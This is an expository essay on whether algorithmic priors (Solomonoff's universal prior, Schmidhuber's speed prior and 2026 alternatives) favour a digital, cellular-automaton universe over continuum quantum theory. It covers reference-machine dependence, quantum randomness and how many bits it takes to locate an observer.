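A short program can have an enormous output, but only the program's length counts. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, where one short rule generates a figure that shows new detail however far one zooms in. A picture of a small piece can take more bits than the whole figure, because its program needs both the rule and the exact location of the piece. A program only a few lines long can print every possible string of letters in order, including every book ever written, but a program that prints only *Romeo and Juliet* has to contain most of the information in the play.

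The same holds for a universe made of cells. Each of Wolfram's rules for a single row fits in eight bits, one for each possible combination of a cell and its two neighbours. The rule is the same size whether the row has ten cells or 10⁹⁸, and an infinite row does not need a number for its length.

A digital world therefore does not have a shorter description just because it contains less. The 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes of 300 qubits add nothing to the length of quantum theory if one short equation governs them all, and neither do the infinitely many points of continuous space. Schmidhuber defends belief in the many worlds of the physicist Hugh Everett because assuming them makes the theory simpler, even though most of them will never be observable. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument for believing in a photon that has passed out of reach. However, a program that prints one observer's actual data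 needs the laws plus information that locates the observer and gives the outcome of every random event.

### The reference machine

Description length depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If U and V are both universal, then U can run any program written for V after first reading an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. The shortest program on U is therefore no longer than the shortest program on V plus the interpreter:

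K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V)

Here K_U(x) is the description length of x on U, and K_U(V) is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so a string's description lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. If a data set takes a billion bits to describe and each interpreter takes a thousand, the two lengths differ by at most one part in a million.

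That is reassuring for compressing a large amount of data, but much less so for comparing two theories. If an automaton theory takes 1,000 bits on a plain machine and a quantum theory that makes the same predictions takes 1,020, the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million, to one in favour of the automaton. On a machine with built-in complex linear algebra, which quantum theory uses to handle amplitudes, the automaton theory might still take 1,000 bits but the quantum theory only 980. The odds would then be about a million to one in favour of the quantum theory. A third machine, with a built-in simulator for cellular automata, could shift the odds back towards the automaton.

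| Reference machine | Automaton theory | Quantum theory | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | about 10⁶ to 1 for the automaton |
| Complex linear algebra built in | 1,000 bits | 980 bits | about 10⁶ to 1 for quantum theory |
| Automaton simulator built in | 940 bits | 1,020 bits | about 10²⁴ to 1 for the automaton |

Switching from the first machine to the second shortens the quantum theory by 40 bits. The theorem allows this if the interpreter is at least 40 bits long, and any real linear algebra package is longer than that. If the interpreter in each direction is 500 bits long, the theorem allows the odds between two theories to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. New data can't correct a bad choice of machine here, because the two theories predict the same data.

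Leuenberger says that the reference machine should be a very simple universal computer. But deciding which computer is simplest requires a measure of simplicity, and that measure would depend on another reference machine. Some very simple universal computers are cellular automata, so a supporter of digital physics who chose one of them would build the conclusion into the prior. Averaging over machines does not help, because someone has to choose the weights.

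One could accept every reasonable machine and keep the whole set of resulting priors, as Benétreau-Dupin recommends for people with little information. In this example the odds would range from a million to one against the automaton to 10²⁴ to one for it, which amounts to having almost no opinion. The universal prior still gives a clear answer when two theories' programs differ in length by much more than the length of any plausible interpreter. On every machine anyone would seriously propose, a theory that needs a separate law of gravity for each of a billion planets has a lower prior than a theory with one law for all of them. Digital physics and quantum mechanics are probably too close in length for the universal prior to clearly favor either.

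### Is a continuum theory long or short?

The lengths in the example are invented. Leuenberger expects the real rules of a digital universe to be simpler than current theories, which define continuous functions in continuous spaces and contain numerical constants. It is worth checking how many bits these features would add.

A digital computer can't follow a continuous change exactly, so a program for a continuum theory needs some code for approximating it. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its current size reaches 2.71828... after one unit of time. A program that takes ten steps, adding a tenth of the current value each time, gets 2.594. With 100 steps it gets 2.705, and with 1,000 steps 2.717. A few more instructions will make it repeat the calculation with ever more steps until the error falls below whatever limit the user sets. The code is the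 same length whether the user wants three digits or three billion. On a plain machine, a program for a continuum theory therefore needs a fixed number of extra bits that a program for an automaton theory doesn't. On a machine with a built-in equation solver, it needs almost no extra bits.

A constant with endless digits can also have a short description if a short program prints them, as with π. The constants that physicists measure are harder to describe briefly because nobody knows a formula for them. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electric force between particles, is about 1/137.036, and physicists know roughly ten of its digits. Each decimal digit takes 3.3 bits, so the known digits take about 33 bits. If the further digits follow no pattern, an exact description of the constant would be infinitely long, and a theory that included it would have a weight of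 zero.

But a theory doesn't have to include digits that nobody has measured. It can leave them open by spreading credence continuously over the possible values, and then lose 3.3 bits for each new digit that experimenters find. An automaton theory that took the constant from measurement would lose the same amount. If its rule instead implied the value, and took only 10 more bits to specify, the theory would gain 23 bits, or a factor of about 8 million. The universal prior could then favor a digital theory because it implied the constant's value, but so far no automaton theory has done this.

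Another difficulty is that the universal prior gives each program a weight but does not divide that weight between different views of what the program describes. Schmidhuber remarks that a simple program could run a version of quantum theory's wave equation in discrete steps. Suppose such a program calculates every amplitude to 50 digits. Someone who believes in the continuum can regard it as an approximation to the true laws, while someone who believes in discrete amplitudes can regard it as the exact law of a world where amplitudes have only 50 digits. If no experiment is precise enough to detect the rounding, both people are using the same program to predict the same data.

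We could compare the views by writing a program for each. The rounding theory's program would need to include the number 50, and the continuum theory's an instruction to continue to any precision. Each addition takes perhaps ten bits, and which is shorter depends on the programming language. Description length therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either discrete or continuous amplitudes.

A deterministic automaton that reproduced quantum mechanics would be a different program, but nobody has written one, so nobody knows its length. Even a finished program would give only an upper limit on the description length, because no general method can find the shortest program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a short proof. Suppose some program could calculate the description length of any string. We could then use it to write a program, V, that goes through all strings in order and prints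 the first one whose description length is greater than the length of V. But because V prints that string, the string's description length is at most the length of V. This contradiction means the calculating program cannot exist. A physicist who finds a neater way to write quantum theory might shorten the program by 30 bits and shift the odds by a factor of a billion without doing any experiment.

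Another of Schmidhuber's arguments against the continuum is that physicists have calculated with real numbers for centuries but have only ever written down finite strings of symbols. He suspects that the real numbers beyond those strings may be a figment of the imagination. He also cites a theorem of logic by which any first-order theory (a standard kind of formal theory) true of an uncountable collection, such as the real numbers, is also true of some countable one. These facts show that we don't need to assume that real numbers exist physically. But they also show that a continuum theory can be written in a few symbols. If prior odds depend only on the length of the laws, describing something infinite does not lower a theory's odds.

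### Does the universal prior assume a computable universe?

A more basic objection, that a prior over programs already assumes the universe is a program, is partly right. As Schmidhuber explains, Solomonoff required only that a computer can calculate the probability of any finite series of observations. The outcomes may be random. Continuum quantum mechanics meets this condition as far as anyone knows, so the universal prior neither rules it out nor presupposes a finite universe. It does, however, give uncomputable laws a credence of zero.

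Wei Dai, who created a mailing list where people discussed such priors, considers that a defect. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, which means telling whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no computer can do this. The aliens provide a free sample, and it answers correctly in every test scientists can think of. Many people are ready to believe the aliens. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud uses the universal prior, so it considers such a box impossible and would attribute the correct answers to chance no matter how many there were.

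In an exchange that began with Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior is only meant to match any computable way of reasoning about the universe, and makes no assumption about the universe itself. Suppose a computable reasoner, perhaps a human being who believes in the box, is equivalent to a 100-bit program. The universal prior is a mixture that includes this program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it gives any outcome at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the reasoner does. The reasoner can therefore never get more than 100 bits ahead of the mixture, even in an uncomputable universe.

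Dai answered with an environment that, at each step, computes which digit the universal prior assigns the higher probability and produces the other one. The prior's best guess is then always wrong, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky objected that counting right and wrong guesses is the wrong test. He expects the prior's probabilities to approach 50 per cent in such a world, so that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated each digit as a fair coin flip. Dai was not satisfied, because someone may have to act on a guess, and he saw no reason to stop looking for something better.

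Yudkowsky seems to be right about prediction, and the halting problem shows how well the universal prior can do. If we number all programs, we can ask the box whether each of the first million halts. If we know how many of them halt, we can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and then we know that the rest never will. This count fits in 20 bits, so over a million answers, a predictor that used the universal prior would do worse than the box by only about 20 bits plus the length of a fixed program. But it would still assign zero probability to the claim that the box does what the aliens say.

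Good predictions are not enough here, because we want to know what to believe about the laws. Schmidhuber proposes a wider class, the formally describable universes. He allows a program to run forever and revise its output, as long as it changes each digit only finitely many times. Such a program can describe the halting problem. It writes 0 for every program, runs them all, and changes a 0 to a 1 whenever a program stops. Every digit is eventually correct, although nobody can tell in general when a 0 is final. A prior over these descriptions can therefore give Dai's black box a positive credence.

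This widens the prior without removing the problem. Dai had already pointed out that a prior for a more powerful reference machine still gives zero credence to machines more powerful than that one. He tried using descriptions in set theory, but they leave out a device that decides every statement of set theory. He later argued more generally that no prior can favour everything with a short description. For any prior, there is a first string to which it gives a probability below some extremely small number with a short name. That is itself a short description of the string, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description should have given the string a much higher probability.

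One can set aside some credence for uncomputable laws, say 0.02, and use program length to divide the remaining 0.98 among computable theories. The 0.02 has to be chosen on grounds other than the universal prior. Schmidhuber would probably choose a smaller number, since he sees no evidence that we need uncomputable quantities to explain the world. But not needing them is a weaker reason to doubt them than searching for them and failing to find them, and it cannot justify a credence of zero.

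Yudkowsky half-jokingly calls himself an "infinite set atheist" because he doubts that infinite sets exist in the physical universe. He says that a reasoner may not need the mathematics of infinity to get the physical world right, but he doesn't say that the mathematics is wrong. He has these doubts partly because infinite sets behave strangely. For example, if we pair each whole number n with 2n, every whole number gets exactly one even partner, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though we got the even numbers by leaving out half of the whole numbers.

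Mathematicians have consistent rules for infinite sets, so the strangeness of these sets is weak evidence about physics. Doubting all physical infinities also goes further than digital physics does. A cellular automaton that extends forever could have finitely many bits in every finite region and still contain infinitely many cells. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in finite information per region should therefore give at most 0.4 to a universe with no physical infinities.

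### The speed prior

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program takes to run. Some cellular automata are universal computers, so one of them could run a program for quantum mechanics if it started from the right pattern. This automaton theory would need only the quantum program and an interpreter, so its program could not be very long. But it might take an extremely long time to calculate what happens in a drop of water.

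Schmidhuber therefore proposed the speed prior, which is based on the most efficient method of computing everything. This method runs all programs at once, giving one program half of the steps, the next a quarter, and so on. It produces every computable universe as quickly as that universe's own fastest program, apart from a constant factor that may be huge. The prior's central postulate is that the total prior probability of everything this method takes longer than a time t to compute is inversely proportional to t.

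He also gives a procedure that samples universes from this prior. The procedure tosses a coin until it comes up heads, doubling a time limit with each toss. It then runs a program, tossing a coin for each bit the program reads and halving the time limit each time. A program of n bits that runs for T steps needs an initial limit of about T × 2ⁿ steps, and the chance of getting a limit that long is about 1 in T × 2ⁿ. The chance of tossing the right n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. Multiplying the two chances shows that doubling the running time halves a program's weight, and adding a bit divides it by four.

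The speed prior can count heavily against quantum mechanics. A cubic centimetre of water contains about 10²³ atoms. Even with a single qubit for each atom, the obvious classical method has to keep track of 2 to the power 10²³ amplitudes, a number with about 3 × 10²² digits. A Planck-scale automaton would need about 4 × 10¹⁴¹ cell updates to run the same volume for a second, a number with only 142 digits. If both theories gave the same predictions and nobody found a faster classical method, the speed prior would make the automaton practically certain, even if its program were 20 or 20,000 bits longer.

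The result again depends on the choice of reference machine. Schmidhuber assumes a classical computer, and classical computers can imitate each other without much loss of speed. But the quantum theory would also run fast on a quantum computer, so the automaton would lose most of its speed advantage.

Schmidhuber defends the postulate by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes or is trying to solve some problem. This programmer may have far more computing power than we do, but is still bound by the limits of computation and would use the fastest method. Schmidhuber also thinks the programmer is less likely to run a calculation the more computation it requires. Observers should therefore expect to live in a universe that requires little computation.

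The argument is reasonable if a programmer with limited computing resources is computing our universe, but digital physics does not require a programmer. Without one, it is unclear why slow universes should be rarer than fast ones. Observers inside would not notice the difference, since a second lasts a second for them even if the computer takes a billion years to calculate it. The argument also does not establish the postulate's exact form. A programmer who wanted to save computing time might just as well give slow universes a total probability of 1/t² or 1/√t.

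A computer can approximate the speed prior to any chosen accuracy, which makes it more practical for prediction than the universal prior, but not a better guide to what exists. The speed prior also assumes more. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber starts from the assumption that a machine generates all observations deterministically, so the speed prior's preference for an automaton is not independent support for digital physics.

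The assumption leads to unusually specific predictions. One is that the universe will not get many times older than it is now. The probability that it lasts 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The universe is now about 13.8 billion years old, so the chance of it lasting 1,024 times longer, to about 14 trillion years, would be less than one in a thousand. This follows from the postulate if later states are at least as hard to compute as earlier ones, because each doubling of the computing time halves the remaining probability. Schmidhuber accepts that nobody can verify this prediction.

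Another prediction is that everything that looks random comes from a short, fast program, known as a pseudorandom generator. Schmidhuber suggested looking for hidden patterns in the times at which neutrons decay and in measurements on pairs of entangled particles. He thought the lack of evidence might only mean that few people had looked. Finding such a generator would strongly support his view, but a failed search would be only weak evidence against it, because the output could look as random as the digits of π and the program might prevent its inhabitants from discovering it. If someone thinks a search would have a 20 per cent chance of finding a generator that exists, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.8.

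Schmidhuber also predicted that algorithms that depend on truly random input from their environment will not scale well in practice. This prediction is a poor test, because programmers routinely run such algorithms on pseudorandom numbers, and the algorithms usually work.

The boldest prediction in the 2003 list is that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would require exponentially growing computing resources. Engineers can test this within decades, unlike predictions about the age of the universe, and the quantum computers built since 2003 have made it possible to begin judging it. If the prediction fails, that would count most directly against the speed prior, but someone could still believe in a digital universe whose computer has no shortage of time.

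### Priors from surprise and from established rules

Two proposals from 2026 try to choose priors without counting the bits in a program. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, asks people what data would surprise them. A student about to test some oddly shaped coins may have no idea what probabilities to assign, but would find 101010101010 or 11111111 very strange. The student can write a procedure that lists strange sequences in ever narrower sets. A prior is compatible with the list if it gives the first set a probability of at most 1/2, the second at most 1/4, the third at most 1/8, and so on.

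Lopez-Wild proves that at least one computable prior is always compatible with such a list, and that a program can keep eliminating incompatible priors as the list grows. The student may still have many priors left, but can mix a series of computable ones with fixed weights. Under each prior in the mixture, the mixture's predictions are expected to approach that prior's own as data accumulate. Choosing the weights remains a matter of judgement.

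This would help someone who had vague expectations about an experiment, such as whether the speed of light depends on direction. It doesn't help anyone choose between theories that predict the same data, because the method assigns priors to data. A Planck-scale automaton that reproduces every quantum prediction would give low probability to the same sequences as quantum mechanics does. People with different opinions about the two theories would come to agree about all future measurements but could disagree forever about whether the cells exist.

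Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, set priors by checking a new theory against rules that well-tested theories obey, such as the conservation of energy. They count the rules that the theory breaks without independent motivation and call the total C. The theory's prior weight is proportional to

exp(−α × C)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They use α = 1, so each violation divides the weight by about 2.7. This is a far gentler penalty than the one for program length. One violation costs as much as 1.4 bits, and a 20-bit difference between two programs is equivalent to about 14 violations.

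The closest parallel to digital physics that Jimenez and colleagues give is the choice physicists faced in 1905 between special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. Lorentz assumed a medium at rest but gave moving objects properties that made the medium impossible to detect, so both theories predicted the same results. Jimenez and colleagues count one violation against the aether theory because it breaks the rule that no state of motion is privileged, which makes the prior odds 2.7 to 1 for relativity. They also consider an optional bonus for a theory that explains a rule instead of merely obeying it, which raises the odds to about 7 to 1.

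A Planck-scale grid with its own state of rest would break the same rule, known as Lorentz invariance. For theories of gravity that violate this rule or locality, Jimenez and colleagues estimate a penalty of two or three violations, which divides the prior weight by 7 to 20. Similar figures seem reasonable for a simple automaton. Its supporters could avoid part of the penalty if they had an independent reason for the grid. They could not claim the bonus on the grounds that a maximum speed follows from the update rule in Zuse's model, because the grid would break Lorentz invariance, and Jimenez and colleagues give no bonus to a theory that relies on breaking another rule for its explanation.

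The result depends on when the list of rules is written. By the standards of 1900, general relativity broke about four rules, so its weight would have been divided by 55. By 1915 physicists had accepted special relativity, and Newton's gravity instead broke at least two rules, which made the odds about 7 to 1 for Einstein. The rules must also cover only what people have tested. In the 1950s many physicists assumed that nature does not distinguish left from right, but nobody had checked this for the weak nuclear force, and a 1957 experiment showed it was false. Experiments that confirm Lorentz invariance at accessible scales do not show that it holds at the Planck length, so a supporter of digital physics can fairly ask for a smaller penalty there.

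Jimenez and colleagues use past disputes to justify the size of the penalty. They estimate that the theory that broke the rules won in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, which corresponds to values of α between about 0.4 and 1.4. This approach has something in common with *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026), which argues that reliabilism can help solve the problem of choosing priors. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A track record is the natural evidence for this, and the coherence prior at least has one to examine. But the record is most informative about disputes that experiments later settled. When physicists abandoned the aether, no experiment had separated Lorentz's theory from Einstein's, so their choice shows what physicists prefer in such cases but not how often that preference leads to the truth.

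## Quantum randomness and the observer's place in the description

Comparing theories by the length of their laws leaves out whatever the laws do not determine, which in quantum mechanics is a great deal. Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2019) describes measuring one qubit repeatedly, alternating between two measurements so that each result gives no information about the next. With photons, we could use crystals whose axes alternate between two directions 45 degrees apart. Every outcome then has a probability of 1/2, and 1,000 measurements give a record like 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

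Although the rule that produces the 1,000-bit record is simple, the record itself is almost certainly complex. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records and fewer than 2²⁰¹ programs of at most 200 bits, so fewer than one record in 2⁷⁹⁹ has a program that short. Each rival theory has to account for these bits somehow.

### What it takes to reproduce the record

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, compares theories by a total of three lengths:

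total = length of the laws + length of the program that locates the observer − log₂(probability of the data)

The last term turns probabilities into bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and an outcome that was certain adds none. We can ignore the observer for now and assume that the laws have the same length in every theory.

If the outcomes are due to true chance, the record has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and adds 1,000 bits. If a hidden pseudorandom generator produces them instead, its code and seed (the number it starts from) might take 200 bits together. The generator makes the record certain, so the record adds no further bits and the total is 800 bits shorter. Each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's weight, so a generator that reproduced the record would be favored over true chance by a factor of about 2⁸⁰⁰, or 10²⁴¹.

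The many-worlds theory is also deterministic, but this does not shorten the description of what the observer sees. Its program computes the wave function without random input and produces all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, each on its own branch. Specifying the observer's branch then takes about 1,000 more bits. Müller cites Tegmark's argument that the quantum state of the whole universe may have a short description even though what an observer sees within one branch is very complex.

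A deterministic automaton shortens the description of the outcomes only if the universe started from a simple pattern. If that pattern is as simple as the single 1 from which rule 30 began, the automaton is itself a hidden generator. But if the outcomes come from details of an arbitrary starting pattern, a program has to list those details, which takes about 1,000 bits for a typical record.

| Source of the outcomes | Bits added to the laws | Odds relative to true chance |
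|---|---|---|
| True chance | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Hidden generator that reproduces the record | 200 | 2⁸⁰⁰ to 1 in favour |
| "Generator" that contains a copy of the record | over 1,000 | somewhat against |
| Many worlds | about 1,000, for the branch | about 1 to 1 |
| Automaton with an arbitrary starting pattern | about 1,000, for the pattern | about 1 to 1 |

With more data, the outcomes can take more bits than the laws. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. A million quantum coin flips would add a million bits, so a generator that reproduced them would shorten the description more than any simplification of the laws could.

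### A generator nobody has found

Schmidhuber thinks such a generator exists. Hutter agrees that finding it would be an improvement, because we could then predict every quantum event that now looks random. His example is the binary digits of π, which begin 11001001000011111101. If a program for π takes 500 bits, treating the digits as random gives a shorter description of the first 100, but the program gives a shorter description of any record much longer than 500 digits.

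The possible gain of 2⁸⁰⁰ is still not evidence that quantum outcomes come from a generator. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the actual record under the hypothesis, and "some 200-bit generator produced this" doesn't specify the generator. Suppose the code takes 50 bits and the seed 150, and every seed is equally likely. Until somebody works out which seeds produce which records, we have no reason to expect this record more than any other that looks random. As far as we can tell, the hypothesis gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as true chance does, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

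If somebody then finds a seed that reproduces the record, the record's probability under the hypothesis rises to at least 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The likelihood ratio becomes 2⁸⁵⁰, and after we subtract 50 bits for the code, the gain is a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰. An unsuccessful search would hardly count against the hypothesis, because a computer that had tried a trillion seeds a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about one in 3 × 10¹⁵ of the possible seeds.

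Someone could also name the generator and seed before the measurements. If the first 30 outcomes then matched, the odds would shift by a factor of a billion in favor of that generator. A match found afterwards counts only if the program is much shorter than the data it reproduces. Among a million arbitrary generators, one will probably match any given 20 outcomes by luck, and specifying which one takes about 20 bits.

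A reasoner who could calculate the universal prior would not have to search for a short program, because the calculation takes every program into account. No computer can do this, so people have to treat the existence of a short program as an open question. Hutter says he has argued elsewhere that believing in true random noise may be unscientific. That could be a good reason to keep looking for patterns, but not to expect them, because someone could say the same about a record that really was random.

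### What tests of randomness can detect

In the thesis *An algorithmic perspective on randomness in quantum mechanics*, Kamminga (2019) explains how a betting strategy can test for randomness. A gambler starts with one dollar and before each digit bets 70 per cent of the money on a 1 and 30 per cent on a 0. The casino doubles the money bet on the correct digit and keeps the rest. If the digits are 1, 1 and 0, the gambler has $1.40, then $1.96, then about $1.18.

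The gambler's money is also a likelihood ratio. If each digit has a 70 per cent chance of being 1, the string 110 has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. For a fair coin the probability is 0.125, so the ratio is 1.176. If a strategy fixed in advance turned one dollar into a million, the odds in favour of the pattern it assumed over a fair coin would be multiplied by a million.

Tests of this kind can detect bias, repetition and correlations between digits. Kamminga shows that an undetermined output need not be random, using the example of a box that always prints 1 in even positions and the result of a coin toss in odd positions. A simple test would detect this pattern, but would not show that the world is deterministic. If a quantum device failed such a test, a faulty detector would be a more likely explanation than a hidden generator.

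Passing the tests is also weak evidence of true randomness, because programmers design pseudorandom generators to pass them. To predict a good generator, you usually have to know its code and narrow down the seed. In 1995 two students broke Netscape's encryption by reverse-engineering its generator and finding that the seed came from the computer's clock, which let them guess it within minutes. The seed of a digital universe might be far too long to guess.

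According to *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, a post on LessWrong, quantum coin flips pass all known tests of randomness and show no apparent bias towards simple patterns. This is evidence that the flips don't come from a poor pseudorandom generator, but a good one could produce the same results, so it is only weak evidence against Schmidhuber's view.

### Finding the observer

Treating a physical theory as a program raises a deeper problem. Solomonoff's method predicts one stream of data, such as everything one person has seen, whereas a theory describes a whole universe. Hutter therefore adds a second program, which reads the universe the first program produces and prints what an observer in it would record. He imagines the observer as a video camera to avoid arguments about human minds.

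Without the second program, an absurd theory would be judged best, one that Hutter calls "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything". It consists of a few lines of code that print all the whole numbers in binary, one after another. If the history of our universe fits into a finite string of bits, it appears somewhere in the output. But saying where it appears takes about as many bits as writing it out, as with *Romeo and Juliet* among all possible books.

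In an ordinary universe, it takes few bits to specify where someone is. Hutter estimates that there have been about 3 × 10²² stars, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits identify the Earth among eight planets, and 33 identify one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111. When astronomers stopped placing the Earth at the centre of their models of the universe, they had to add a few bits for its position and a rule for converting coordinates, but they saved more through simpler and more accurate laws.

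These bits often cancel when two theories are compared. An automaton theory and a quantum theory that describe the same stars, planets and people both need the 111 bits. The many-worlds theory isn't at a disadvantage here either. Both a single-world quantum program and a many-worlds program must follow the wave function, find the observer in it and convert the physical state into what the observer sees. The single-world program then needs 1,000 bits to specify the random outcomes, and the many-worlds program needs 1,000 bits to specify the branch.

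The cancellation can fail if the outcomes are not equally likely. For example, photons might go one way with probability 3/4 and the other way with probability 1/4. A typical record of 1,000 photons then has 750 outcomes of the first kind, which add about 0.415 bits each, and 250 of the second, which add 2 bits each, for a total of about 811 bits. A many-worlds program that treated all branches alike would need one bit per photon, or 1,000 in all, which is a disadvantage of a factor of 2¹⁸⁹. To avoid this, the program must include the Born rule, a short rule that weights each branch by its squared amplitude. Single-world quantum mechanics uses the same rule to calculate probabilities.

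The hypotheses could also differ in the length of the program needed to convert physical states into observations. Fredkin estimates that if an automaton's cells are near the Planck length, an electron is a pattern spread over more than 10⁶⁰ bits. A program would have to recognise electrons among the cells and then cameras among the electrons. For quantum theory, it would have to find cameras in a wave function. Nobody has written either program, but a 20-bit difference in their lengths would matter as much as the difference between the laws in the earlier example.

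The program's length also depends on how it specifies places. If it uses coordinates, it needs about 10 more bits when observers are a thousand times more thinly spread. If it lists the observers and picks one, empty space makes no difference, but having a thousand times as many observers adds about 10 bits. A theory that predicts an enormous universe may therefore have a short program for its laws and a longer one for locating the observer.

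The extreme case is a program that runs all possible programs, like the one behind the speed prior. To predict anything with it, we would have to specify which of those programs is our universe, and that requires an ordinary theory. Hutter concludes that the combination of the two is only slightly longer than the ordinary theory alone and never better by more than a constant.

### The Born rule and the universal prior

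The universal prior may seem to conflict with quantum mechanics, because it favours short programs and no short program produces a random record. *Born rule or universal prior?*, another LessWrong post, considered the description length of the results of a million quantum coin flips. The Born rule implies about a million bits. The post argued that the universal prior implies substantially fewer, so we would have to choose between the two.

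*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* sharpens the argument. Suppose an observer has seen a million fair-looking flips. Every program consistent with those flips already contains the bits needed to produce them. A program that then prints 1,000 heads needs only a few more bits, whereas one that prints a particular random-looking sequence of the same length needs about 1,000 more. The universal prior should therefore give high probability to the flips becoming orderly, which no experiment has ever found.

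The argument holds for each random-looking sequence, but not for all of them together. One very short program copies its input to its output. Because the universal prior feeds random bits to the machine, this program behaves like a fair coin and gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ continuations a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A program that copies a million digits and then prints only heads needs perhaps 30 more bits, for a few extra instructions and the number 1,000,000, so it has about a billionth of the copying program's weight. The observer should therefore give 1,000 heads a probability of about one in a billion, which is far higher than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ but still small. Other orderly continuations also get small shares of the probability, and nearly all the rest goes to sequences that look random.

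A commenter pointed out that a sudden change is unlikely because specifying when it happens takes extra bits. Another replied that some large numbers have very short descriptions, so the prior assigns a higher probability to a change after a million flips than to one after 837,201. This is true, and Müller gives a similar result. After n ones in a row, the universal prior assigns a probability of roughly 1/n to a zero coming next for most n, but a higher one when n has an unusually short description. This is strange, but few numbers have descriptions short enough for it to matter.

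The first post's author later proposed testing the universal prior by flipping a quantum coin and searching for a short program that reproduces the results. Failure to find one would count as evidence against the prior. Dai asked which prior we should then move towards. If towards a fair coin, we must have given the fair coin some weight from the start. But a mixture of the universal prior and a fair coin is itself a universal prior, so we would only have updated within it. The author accepted this and added a note saying that the post was wrong because it had pictured the prior as a mixture of programs that each print one fixed infinite string.

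Yudkowsky's argument against Dai implies that if the copying program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the universal prior gives every record at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that a fair coin does. According to the second post, experiments should reveal this factor. But the factor applies once to the whole record, not at each flip, so after enough flips almost nothing is left to detect. Someone can therefore use the universal prior and believe in true chance. The prior does not require a hidden generator, and the apparent randomness of quantum outcomes does not refute it.

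### Starting from the observer

Applying the universal prior directly to observers avoids needing a separate rule to locate them. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* treats conscious beings as patterns of information and weights each pattern by its probability under the universal prior. Müller goes further and leaves the external world out of the postulates.

In Müller's theory, an observer's state is a finite string of bits that encodes everything the observer remembers and perceives, consciously or not. At each step the observer gains one bit. If the present state is 1011, the chance that the next bit is 1 is

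P(10111) / P(1011)

where P is a version of the universal prior, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Müller regards these as real chances and not as degrees of belief. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is unable to believe anything.

Such chances would normally depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Müller therefore counts something as a prediction only if it holds on every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness but leaves mainly statements about the long run, because a suitable choice of machine can give the next bit almost any probability.

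Müller proves three results about the long run. The simplest is that regularities tend to persist. If a program can check for a pattern, and the pattern can always continue, then the chance that it fails at the next step approaches zero the longer it holds.

Another theorem gives a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ that the observer's chances will come ever closer to those given by a given computable law with a description length of K bits. This lower bound is higher for laws with shorter descriptions. An observer whose chances follow such a law can predict them by imagining the computation that generates the law. This computation contains much more than the observer's own bits, and Müller identifies it with what we call the external world. It has simple rules and a simple beginning, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. It also has random input, so individual outcomes can be as complex as in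 quantum mechanics.

The third result explains why observers seem to share a world. Suppose Alice sees Bob in her world. The laws of her world give probabilities for what Bob will see next, and these may at first differ from the probabilities that the postulates give for Bob himself. Müller proves that the two converge if Bob keeps gaining bits forever and never forgets any. If Bob's state contains too little information, they can remain far apart, and Müller then calls the Bob whom Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie".

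The theory assumes that observers are strings of bits and that the universal prior governs them. It also assumes that observers never forget anything, which Müller considers a defect and had not yet fixed in 2019. He also does not know whether an observer's probabilities are certain to converge to some computable law. The theorem gives a minimum probability of convergence to each law, but these minimums need not add up to 1, so he assumes convergence for most of the paper.

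The theory also seems better at explaining why laws are simple than why ours are as complicated as they are. If the laws of our universe take 16,000 bits, the lower of Hutter's guesses, the theorem guarantees them a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. The guaranteed minimum is far higher for a world in which every bit is 0. One could answer that the theory predicts what comes next from an observer's present state, so someone who remembers a complicated world should expect it to continue. But anyone who reasons by Solomonoff's method would expect that, whether or not an external world exists.

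Müller's theory gives digital physics little support. It derives computable laws from a prior built from programs, so the result cannot be independent evidence that laws are computable. Its computation is not deterministic and need not consist of cells in space. Müller contrasts it with the proposals of Zuse, Schmidhuber, 't Hooft and Lloyd, which match parts of a computer to regions of space. In a more speculative part of the paper, he lets observers forget and shows that distant measurements can then be more strongly correlated than any local classical model allows. But in the worked example the correlations also exceed what quantum mechanics allows, so the argument does not single out quantum mechanics.

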